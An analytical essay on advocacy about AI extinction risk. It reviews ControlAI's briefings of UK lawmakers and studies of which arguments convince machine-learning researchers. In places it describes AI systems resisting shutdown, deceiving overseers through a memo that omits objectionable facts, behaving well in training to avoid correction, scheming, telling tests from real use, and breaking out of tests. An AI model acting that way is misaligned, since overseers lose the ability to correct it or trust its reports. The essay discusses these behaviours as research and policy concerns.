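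If legislators respond to AI bills as they did to the veterans' bills, briefings on a new federal AI agency would mostly persuade those who already favour regulation. That could be enough where one party has the votes to pass a bill alone, but it wouldn't help a bill that needs support from both parties. Briefings might persuade more legislators to back a narrower measure, such as protection for employees who report dangers.

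The Danish research also suggests that advocates should reach legislators before those legislators take a public position, and that a private conversation may work better than a hearing where members have to defend their views. This advice is an inference from experiments on other subjects, but it becomes more important if the parties harden their positions on AI. Most legislators will probably give a warning about AI catastrophe less weight than the Brazilian officials gave a study on an uncontroversial subject.

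## What advocates learned from briefing lawmakers in person

The main evidence on how lawmakers respond to in-person warnings of AI catastrophe comes from the advocates who gave them. They could watch legislators react, which they couldn't have done by email. But they also believe in their cause, choose which results to publish, and sometimes use those results to raise money.

The most detailed accounts come from ControlAI, a UK-based non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, gave 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff only. About halfway through these briefings, she set out her pitch in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), and she later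 updated it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament at the start, so García Martínez wrote to members she didn't know, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. She estimates, presumably from impression rather than a questionnaire, that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. A 45-minute briefing let parliamentarians ask questions they feared were silly. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear about the risks.

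### What happens in a briefing

García Martínez recommends keeping about 80 percent of a pitch the same and using the rest to try out new arguments. Her own pitch relies first on authority. She shows parliamentarians the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Parliamentarians sometimes remark on a name they know, such as Bill Gates, and she can then explain why these people are worried. If she simply said that AI could cause human extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to prove it, although she is an economist by training. On loss of control, she also cites a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

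She then explains that AI is "grown, not built", a phrase she borrowed from other campaigners. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, learns patterns from huge amounts of data, and its developers can learn little about how it works by looking inside it. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. García Martínez keeps the explanation short so that parliamentarians who support a campaign can remember it when they have to explain their support to constituents and colleagues.

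After this groundwork, she can describe a laboratory finding. Her example was a December 2024 paper by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The paper found that leading models were capable of scheming, which roughly means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Some listeners assume that only a conscious or evil system could scheme, so she recommends correcting that misconception before presenting the finding.

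She next compares AI with other dangerous industries and asks why it should be treated differently. Engineers have to show that a bridge can hold several times its expected load, drug companies have to run trials, and regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. García Martínez points out that anyone who rejects the argument has to say either that those standards are too strict or that AI isn't similar enough. The second reply has some force, because engineers know how bridges fail and can test for it, while nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence. But the lack of a test could also be a reason for more caution. She tries to keep the example short because the conversation can easily shift to bridges.

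To show that voters care, she brings press articles and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov. In the poll, 79 percent of respondents supported creating a UK AI regulator, and 87 percent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Bringing this evidence makes sense if British parliamentarians resemble the European Commission, where Stevens and Willems found that interest groups gained more by emphasising public support than by emphasising expert information.

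Finally, she asks the parliamentarian to do something specific, usually to support ControlAI's campaign statement. After one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she started mentioning the next steps earlier in the conversation.

Most parliamentarians heard several of these arguments together, so it is hard to tell which ones persuaded them. One hint comes from an article by Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) relies heavily on authority, citing Anthropic's chief executive, the head of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. Hunt may have chosen these sources without any help from ControlAI, but a non-specialist can repeat this kind of evidence in public without having to defend the technical details.

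### The objections briefers met

Some parliamentarians and staff found it hard to fear AI because the AI they used was unimpressive. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She responds with real examples of worrying AI behaviour, but says these help only partly. She also jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. She may be right, though a backflip only shows that machines are improving and is not evidence that anyone will lose control of them.

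Others were defeatist. They said governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, so they couldn't expect to manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replies that this is why governments should act now, before companies release technologies that nobody can uninvent. She explains the urgency but doesn't show that governments can regulate AI. She could add that only a few companies build the most advanced systems, which should make them easier to supervise than millions of people posting videos.

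One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks, saying, "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Most people quickly admit that they don't. This shows only that boards aren't enough on their own, since regulators don't always prevent harm either. More generally, when someone says that a disaster just won't happen, she asks questions until she finds the belief that claim depends on.

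Parliamentarians also suggested that executives exaggerate AI's dangers to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to warn the public.

Parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a briefing wasted their time, so García Martínez pays more attention to what they do afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague or signing the statement. This is a good habit, but nobody has tested whether her answers to these objections change minds or whether the people who accepted them already nearly agreed.

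### What the signing rate can show

By May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5 percent, according to an evaluation of ControlAI that lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, wrote with a co-author. Torchbearer Community is a campaign group that is far from independent of ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded it and belong to it, and it lists 140,000 messages to lawmakers among the two organisations' joint achievements. ControlAI also provided some of the data and was able to comment on a draft. The evaluators disclose the conflict of interest and invite criticism, which helps, but they also conclude that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

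Many lawmakers who signed the statement surely worry about extinction, but a signature alone doesn't show how much. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. That is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The statement then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP could sign because the Labour government had made that promise, and a Conservative could sign because the government hadn't kept it.

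The 48.5 percent covers only parliamentarians who didn't already support the campaign when they were briefed. It excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. These exclusions are reasonable, and they make the figure more informative than the "~1 in 2" in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), which doesn't explain whom that figure covers.

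They also mean that many of the signatures didn't come from briefings. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held a little over 160 meetings. If 160 meetings had each been a first briefing for a different parliamentarian who hadn't yet signed, and 48.5 percent of them then signed, that would account for only about 78 signatories. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have signed some other way. The true number is probably higher, because some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. Lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

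Colleagues may have recruited some of the signatories who weren't briefed. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to recruit, but that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself as supporters introduced their colleagues. If so, the briefings may have led to more signatures than the 48.5 percent suggests. But some of the unbriefed signatories may have already agreed with the statement, in which case some of those who signed after a briefing would probably have signed without one.

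ControlAI briefed only people who had agreed to a meeting. Andrea writes that the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, of whom there are roughly 1,700. If ControlAI wrote to all of them, only about 7 percent had accepted a first briefing with García Martínez by February 2026, so the selection effect could be large.

The rise from one in three to about one in two may have causes other than a better pitch. In the later briefings, advocates could point to more colleagues who had already signed, and some of those briefings probably came through introductions to sympathetic people. People briefed in 2024 had also had another year to sign. AI was also in the news more often, and García Martínez herself thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress made parliamentarians more interested.

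ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by using a waiting list. Suppose 100 parliamentarians agree to a meeting. ControlAI emails all of them the statement on the first day, briefs 50 chosen at random straight away, and briefs the other 50 three months later. If 24 of the first group and 10 of the second have signed just before the second group is briefed, the briefings probably account for about 14 of the 24 signatures. The test would probably underestimate the effect, because signatories might persuade colleagues still on the waiting list, as seems to have happened with Zelizer's briefings in an American legislature.

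García Martínez reports that when ControlAI first showed its statement to a number of staff and MPs, they all told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." Politicians did sign it. Whatever the signers believe, their signatures are enough, without a control group, to show that a British politician can now put their name to a sentence about human extinction, and that staff can misjudge what their own bosses are willing to say.

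### How large and how fast

The evaluators say that ControlAI has signed up about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, which appears to be too high. The 125 signatories would be 8.9 percent of about 1,404 parliamentarians, but the total is roughly 1,680 to 1,780. The House of Commons has 650 members, and the House of Lords, whose size changes, has recently had roughly 750 to 850. The Scottish Parliament, the Northern Ireland Assembly and the Welsh Senedd had 129, 90 and 60 at the time. The signatories were therefore about 7 percent of all parliamentarians.

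The total of 1,404 is close to the size of the Commons and Lords alone, so the evaluators may have counted the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures but not those legislatures' other members. The 93 signatories at Westminster were about 6 percent of the two Houses.

Lgonza and the co-author also compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and call it one of the fastest at recruiting, with about 94 parliamentarians a year. The closest competitor was the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, which signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. But the evaluators count from December 2024, while García Martínez says ControlAI's briefings began in September. Counting from September reduces the rate to about 75 a year. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, so the People's Pledge recruited MPs much faster.

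ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge, which had a wealthy Labour donor as its chairman, an early signature from Boris Johnson and a poll in which 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI had about three people working on the UK Parliament and a subject that most members knew little about. Its campaign seems efficient, though whether it was "among the fastest" depends on which campaigns you count.

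### Accounts from Washington

Advocates in Washington have mostly met congressional staff rather than elected members, and they report interest more often than commitment. The earliest of these accounts, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* by Akash and hath, covers 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. He had helped draft the extinction statement and mentioned it in his meetings once it was public.

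Most staff were open-minded, though Akash had expected them to dismiss extinction risk as science fiction. They were grateful for the chance to ask what a large language model is, and they usually had no firm views on AI risk. Many seemed worried but had no plans to act, and were glad that someone else was thinking about it. Akash estimates that about 10 percent of the offices were considering AI legislation. Only about four staff members, three Democrats and one Republican, cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. He thinks most of the trip's value probably came from finding them.

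Akash's and ControlAI's success rates measure different things. Akash counted people who might help to pass a law, and found four in 50 to 70 meetings, or about 6 to 8 percent. ControlAI's 48.5 percent counts signatures, and would surely be lower by Akash's standard. The two also made different arguments. Akash usually included loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely emphasised it, which he later regretted, so his friendly reception is weak evidence of how staff would have responded to ControlAI's message.

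Many staff asked Akash whether he had a draft bill, and he didn't. He concluded that bringing one, with a one-page summary, makes people take an advocate more seriously. A British parliamentarian had much the same complaint, asking what he or she could do about superintelligence.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group founded in June 2023, did bring lawmakers a draft bill, which it published in April 2024 and rewrote a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The new version relied more on private auditors and less on government officials. García Martínez noticed little difference between parties in her meetings in Britain. She thinks a member's background matters more, such as whether they trained in computer science or have a child who works in technology. These experiences are compatible if parties disagree less about a new danger than about what government should do about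 it, as the state AI laws studied by Jacobson and colleagues suggest.

Green-Lowe, the centre's executive director, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years, though the centre met many of the same people repeatedly. Congressional offices accepted the centre's edits to three bills, none of which passed. He blames an unusually unproductive Congress, which is plausible but also spares the centre blame. He was writing a fundraising appeal, and warned that the centre would have to close unless it received new money within 30 days. He therefore had a strong reason to make its record look good, which makes his admission that the bills failed more credible.

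Green-Lowe also concedes that even unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two, because offices find it easier to humour them than to offend them. He thinks it is a better sign when senior staff keep meeting a group and ask for its advice unprompted. Staff often ask him what other groups think of a proposal. Most offices want to back only bills that might pass, so an advocate who proves the danger is real may still fail if the staff member can't see who else would support the bill.

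Nearly all these accounts report staff members' views secondhand, through the advocates who met them. *Talking to Congress* does too, drawing on ten discussions with current and former congressional staff about whether messages from constituents influence policy. Wagstaff's advice is more direct, but she was a scientist on a fellowship rather than a career staff member.

### From a signature to a law

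ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies have much better access to the ministers who write government policy. Lgonza and the co-author used government disclosures to count ministers' meetings about AI between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. They found that industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 across 350 meetings at the technology department. That ratio fits their count of 314 industry meetings, which would leave 36 others, but elsewhere they count only 28 non-industry voices, which would make the ratio 11.2 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, more than all 28 non-industry voices combined, and ControlAI had none.

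The imbalance is large by either count, but the evaluators rightly add that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and isn't in itself evidence of undue influence. It's also impossible to tell from the counts which of the industry's arguments worked. A lobbyist's account of those meetings would be as one-sided as ControlAI's, but it would at least show the arguments the briefers had to compete with.

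ControlAI's supporters have done more than sign its statement. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar last-resort power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

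In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the wider push for a ban, which includes a similar bill in the United States, to growing fears of AI escaping human control. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

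Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law. The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November 2026, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it is unlikely to get much further without government support.

The letter to Burnham suggests that support for a ban had become fairly common among the people most interested in the subject. A ban is a much stronger demand than the regulation in ControlAI's statement. We can't credit the briefings with all of this support, because several AI systems had broken out of tests that summer, which gave MPs other reasons to sign.

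Other campaigns suggest that ControlAI would need far more signatures, or something besides signatures, to change the law. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, has won the support of 246 parliamentarians for its bill over about five and a half years, nearly twice ControlAI's total. But lgonza and the co-author credit only one of the eight campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, with achieving legislation. It led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and had signatures from 412 MPs (about 64 percent of the Commons), letters from around 200,000 people and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

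ControlAI's strategy is based on the view that the main obstacle is ignorance. Alfour, who devised it, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of the danger, and that other organisations wrongly act as though the difficulty were persuading them. A commenter on the essay replied that it isn't yet clear whether demanding a moratorium achieves more than building support for the UK's AI Security Institute and better testing. García Martínez's briefings support Alfour's claim that many parliamentarians knew little about AI. But about half of those who heard the argument still didn't sign, and by September 2026 the government had heard it from more than 70 parliamentarians and rejected it.

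## Which arguments machine-learning researchers find convincing

The famous names in ControlAI's briefings would probably persuade machine-learning researchers less than they persuade parliamentarians, so an advocate has to rely mostly on the argument itself. Three small studies suggest what works. Researchers rated texts about AI safety in the first, discussed two arguments with an interviewer in the second, and reported how well they knew the subject's main ideas in the third. People sympathetic to AI safety work ran all three studies, so they had more reason to look for better ways of presenting the arguments than for flaws in them.

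### Eight texts and 28 readers

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns report a pilot study of introductions to AI safety. They randomly selected people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. About 28 of those selected went through eight texts and talks, including one by Gates, and rated on seven-point scales how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

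The table gives the approximate order on each scale. A range means that several items scored about the same.

| Text or talk | Author's work | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Machine-learning professor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Postdoctoral fellow, not an AI researcher | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
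| Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Professor working on language models | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Researcher at OpenAI | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | AI professor and textbook author | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | 6–7 | Not ranked | 4–7 |
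| Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Combining the three scales, Gates and Burns ranked Steinhardt's material first, followed by Gates's and Bowman's, then Schulman's and Russell's. Cotra's did poorly and Carlsmith's did worst. Gates and Burns conclude that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written for them by other machine-learning researchers.

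In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted empirical evidence and realism instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction. Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith are popular with effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the work on AI risk. An advocate from that movement who sends researchers a personal favourite may therefore choose badly.

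The author's profession doesn't explain all the ratings. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, was rated near the top, and Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, was rated near the bottom. The content may matter more. Gates's talk was about what other machine-learning researchers think, while Christiano's described research directions in alignment, which may not interest someone who isn't yet convinced that alignment is a problem.

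### The best-rated and worst-rated arguments

The arguments in Steinhardt's blog posts and Carlsmith's talk both end with AI systems behaving in ways their designers didn't want. The table lists the steps of each argument. The percentages come from the 2021 report that Carlsmith's talk is based on, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Steinhardt | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
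| 1 | In nature, more of the same thing can produce something new. Enough uranium in one place starts a chain reaction. | By 2070, people will be able to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation (65%). |
| 2 | This has happened in machine learning. Larger language models learned to do new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. | People will have strong incentives to build and use such AI (80%). |
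| 3 | Today's systems are therefore an incomplete guide to future ones. | Building a safe version will be much harder than building an unsafe one that looks attractive to use (40%). |
| 4 | Thought experiments can help to fill the gap. | Some of these systems will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage (65%). |
| 5 | In one of them, a model behaves well in training to avoid correction, then behaves differently afterwards. | They will permanently disempower almost all of humanity (40%). |
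| 6 | | This will be an existential catastrophe (95%). |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six numbers gives about 5 percent.

Steinhardt starts with things that have already happened, which a researcher can check. He gets to the danger only in the last step, so a reader who rejects that step can still agree with most of the argument. Carlsmith's case is almost entirely a chain of forecasts, and anyone who rejects one of the first five has no reason to accept the conclusion. For this reason alone, Steinhardt's argument would probably get higher agreement scores, even from readers who thought both arguments equally well made.

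Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report to put rough probabilities on loosely defined claims, because the foundation preferred even rough numbers to words like "plausible". Researchers who are used to numbers from experiments may see these estimates as false precision.

The study can't separate the effects of style, structure, author and conclusion. An experiment could do this by writing Steinhardt's and Carlsmith's conclusions in both styles, removing the authors' names and giving each reader one of the four versions at random. If ratings vary as much as they did in the pilot, the experiment would need about 75 readers per version to reliably detect a half-point difference.

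### Whether the popular texts changed anyone's mind

Several commenters on the study suspected that researchers liked Steinhardt's posts because the posts contain so little about extinction. An article unrelated to AI risk might have scored even better. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether a text had changed anyone's view of the risk, so they can't rule out this explanation.

The commenters also disagreed about what advocates should do with the result. One guessed that reading Steinhardt wouldn't change what a researcher does, but that watching Gates's talk would at least teach them that alignment is a real research field. Another thought an uncontroversial text could get researchers thinking about the subject and make them more receptive to stronger claims later. This approach alarmed a third commenter, because persuasive techniques work just as well for false arguments.

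One reader objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. Gates replied by citing earlier interviews that had explored researchers' objections. Another reply suggested that AI researchers and effective altruists have different goals, and that even if the risk is high, someone with a selfish worldview could rationally keep working on AI. This difference in goals may explain why a convinced researcher doesn't change jobs, but not why so many researchers think the argument is wrong.

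The exact order of the texts is also uncertain. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about 29 percent of the time if there were no real difference. The calculation assumes that separate groups gave the two scores, but the same people gave both, so a test that accounts for this might find somewhat stronger evidence. The low ranking of Carlsmith's talk is more believable because it came last or joint last on all three scales.

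Everyone also went through the material in the same order. Russell and Bowman came first, then Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates and Schulman. Carlsmith may have seemed especially speculative because it came straight after Steinhardt. The material took about three and a half hours to get through, and few busy researchers would give up that much time, so those who did may not be typical.

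The participants knew who had written each text, and a well-known professor's speculation may sound more insightful than a stranger's. They had also been emailing with Gates, who had not yet paid them when they rated Gates's talk. Gates doubts that this affected the ratings much, since participants criticised the material freely in their comments.

### Where researchers stopped agreeing

The earlier interviews give a better idea of why researchers reject the arguments. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates randomly selected 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it probably didn't attract only people who were already worried. But usually fewer than 5 percent of those contacted took part,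 and Gates suspects that those who did were unusually sociable or wanted the payment.

Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI system as a company's chief executive, and put two arguments to them. The first was about alignment. The owner tells the system to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates argued that nobody yet knows how to translate human values fully into something a machine can optimise, so a highly intelligent system will pursue something slightly different from what its designers intended, which is dangerous.

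The second argument concerned the system's incentives. Staying switched on helps the system achieve whatever goal it has, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct, because its plans fail when people shut it down. The system takes this into account when it plans. It also needs human approval, so it writes its managers a memo that leaves out the information they would object to.

Fifty-five of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument called it valid at some point, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the incentives argument said the same of that one. This way of counting is generous because it can include people who also called the argument invalid. Fifty-eight of the 95 called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Many of them were probably working out what they thought as they talked.

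Some researchers disagreed before they reached either argument. Twenty-two percent thought humanity would never build AI this general, usually because they didn't see progress so far leading to it. Of those who expected it eventually, 40 percent estimated it would take 50 to 200 years. The researchers gave these answers before ChatGPT was released, and some would probably answer differently now.

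Others accepted that such AI would arrive but rejected the alignment argument. *Interviews* lists their common reasons:

- Researchers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, and society copes with them.
- Developers will test systems and fix problems before release.
- Designers won't give a system an objective that leads to dangerous behaviour.
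- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

The comparison with humans is reassuring only if AI systems remain about as powerful as people. A dishonest chief executive can ruin a company, but colleagues, courts and a finite lifespan limit the damage. The objection about testing, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, fails if a system can tell when it is being tested.

Researchers mostly answered the incentives argument by saying that designers wouldn't set a goal that gave a system such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would oversee it. The first reply overlooks the argument's claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down. The second is also incomplete, because in Gates's example the system deceives the people overseeing it. A researcher could still reasonably believe that several independent checks would catch the deception.

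Seventeen of the 97 said they worried more about people misusing AI than about misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

### Which researchers were sympathetic

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for characteristics that predicted which researchers would accept the arguments. Researchers rarely accepted them unless they expected general AI to arrive someday. Those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to be sympathetic.

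Sympathetic researchers also tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written. This is some evidence against the idea that only marginal figures take the danger seriously. But Gates checked many relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some will have appeared by chance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, seemed more sympathetic than those in computer vision, though Gates calls the data on research fields chaotic and says not to trust them.

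Accepting an argument didn't usually make researchers want to work on the problem. Only 13 of the 55 who answered said they might be interested in alignment research, and nearly all of them said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or an incentive. Among those who weren't interested, some said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, and others wanted to see examples of it in existing systems first.

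Gates concludes that advocates should offer researchers concrete problems close to their current work instead of general philosophical ideas. Another set of interviews supports this. *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy* (Hyams, 2022) describes an "engineering mindset" among leading AI and biotechnology researchers, many of whom highly value pursuing interesting research for its own sake. An interesting technical problem might attract such researchers to safety work even if they think extinction is unlikely.

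### What the interviews changed

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to take a new action at work.

These results are encouraging for one conversation, but the question didn't ask which way people's beliefs had changed. A researcher who left the interview more confident that the danger was imaginary could truthfully say yes. People who never called the alignment argument valid were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who did. They may have found the conversation interesting without becoming more worried. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, since Gates had both interviewed them and asked the follow-up question.

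All 12 people who reported a new action had either said no to working on alignment or not answered that question. None of the 11 people who had expressed interest and answered the follow-up reported one. This could easily be chance, though Gates calls it strange. If each of the 11 had a 15 percent chance of acting, there would be a roughly one-in-six chance that none did. Either way, researchers' stated interest was a poor guide to what they later reported doing.

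### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether researchers reject AI safety arguments because they don't know them. About 10 percent of the people he contacted responded. Most of the 111 respondents were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship programme Field took part in.

Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from the AI safety literature. One was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Gates's incentives argument. A third was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to design AI around what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

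| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Of the survey's respondents, 21 percent knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and about another 16 percent knew a little about it. The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.

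Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only about 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least one in seven therefore accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing the term.

Respondents who knew the terms were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. The correlations were weak, though Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Familiarity with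 any of the terms was almost unrelated to believing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Even if the correlation were strong, it wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Someone who enjoys thinking about the distant future might both learn the terms and take the risk seriously. Most people who know a term like "instrumental convergence" probably learned it from authors who think the danger is real, and researchers who found those authors unconvincing may have stopped reading early.

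The safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. They know the terms from their jobs, and they were much less likely than the others to think the risks are overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that gap would produce a correlation of about −0.18 even if familiarity were unrelated to opinion among the other respondents.

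### Tools and agents

Field also describes two outlooks among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own.

The outlooks help explain why people can misunderstand each other. Someone who sees AI as a tool may hear a warning about self-preservation as a confused claim that software has feelings, when the speaker means only that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films.

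However, Field identified the outlooks from answers that tended to go together, not by sorting people into two groups. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it. An advocate who assumes that every sceptic sees AI as only a tool will misjudge many of them.

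### Whether reading an argument helps

Field's reading experiment is a better test of whether exposure causes concern, because he assigned the texts at random. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The three warnings had about the same effect as the magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

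Field suggests that this resistance reflects stable worldviews, but the experiment is too small to support a strong conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a shift of a few tenths of a point on the five-point scale. Reading for less than five minutes is also a weak test of whether an argument can change a professional's mind.

Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible of the four. Their complaints about the readings resembled those in the earlier study by Gates and Burns. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, because progress might slow or stop.

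*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers more recent evidence, though not from a sample of machine-learning researchers. It compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

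In Field's survey, people who knew more about the subject tended to be more concerned, but at Harvard, those who knew more tended to shift less towards concern. These findings are compatible because experts have usually heard the main arguments already, so hearing them again gives them little reason to change their estimates. Newcomers are hearing the arguments for the first time and may also find it harder to spot a weak step. The Harvard study doesn't show whether their new estimates lasted beyond the event.

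### Evidence that came after the studies

In 2022, researchers asked for empirical evidence and for examples in existing systems. Advocates now have more such evidence. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that leading models were capable of scheming, and Bengio and colleagues have since described models that can tell tests from real use. The second finding bears directly on the objection that developers will catch problems by testing. Field's survey probably came too early to reflect the effect of either finding, since he ran it as part of a summer fellowship and published the results in January 2025.

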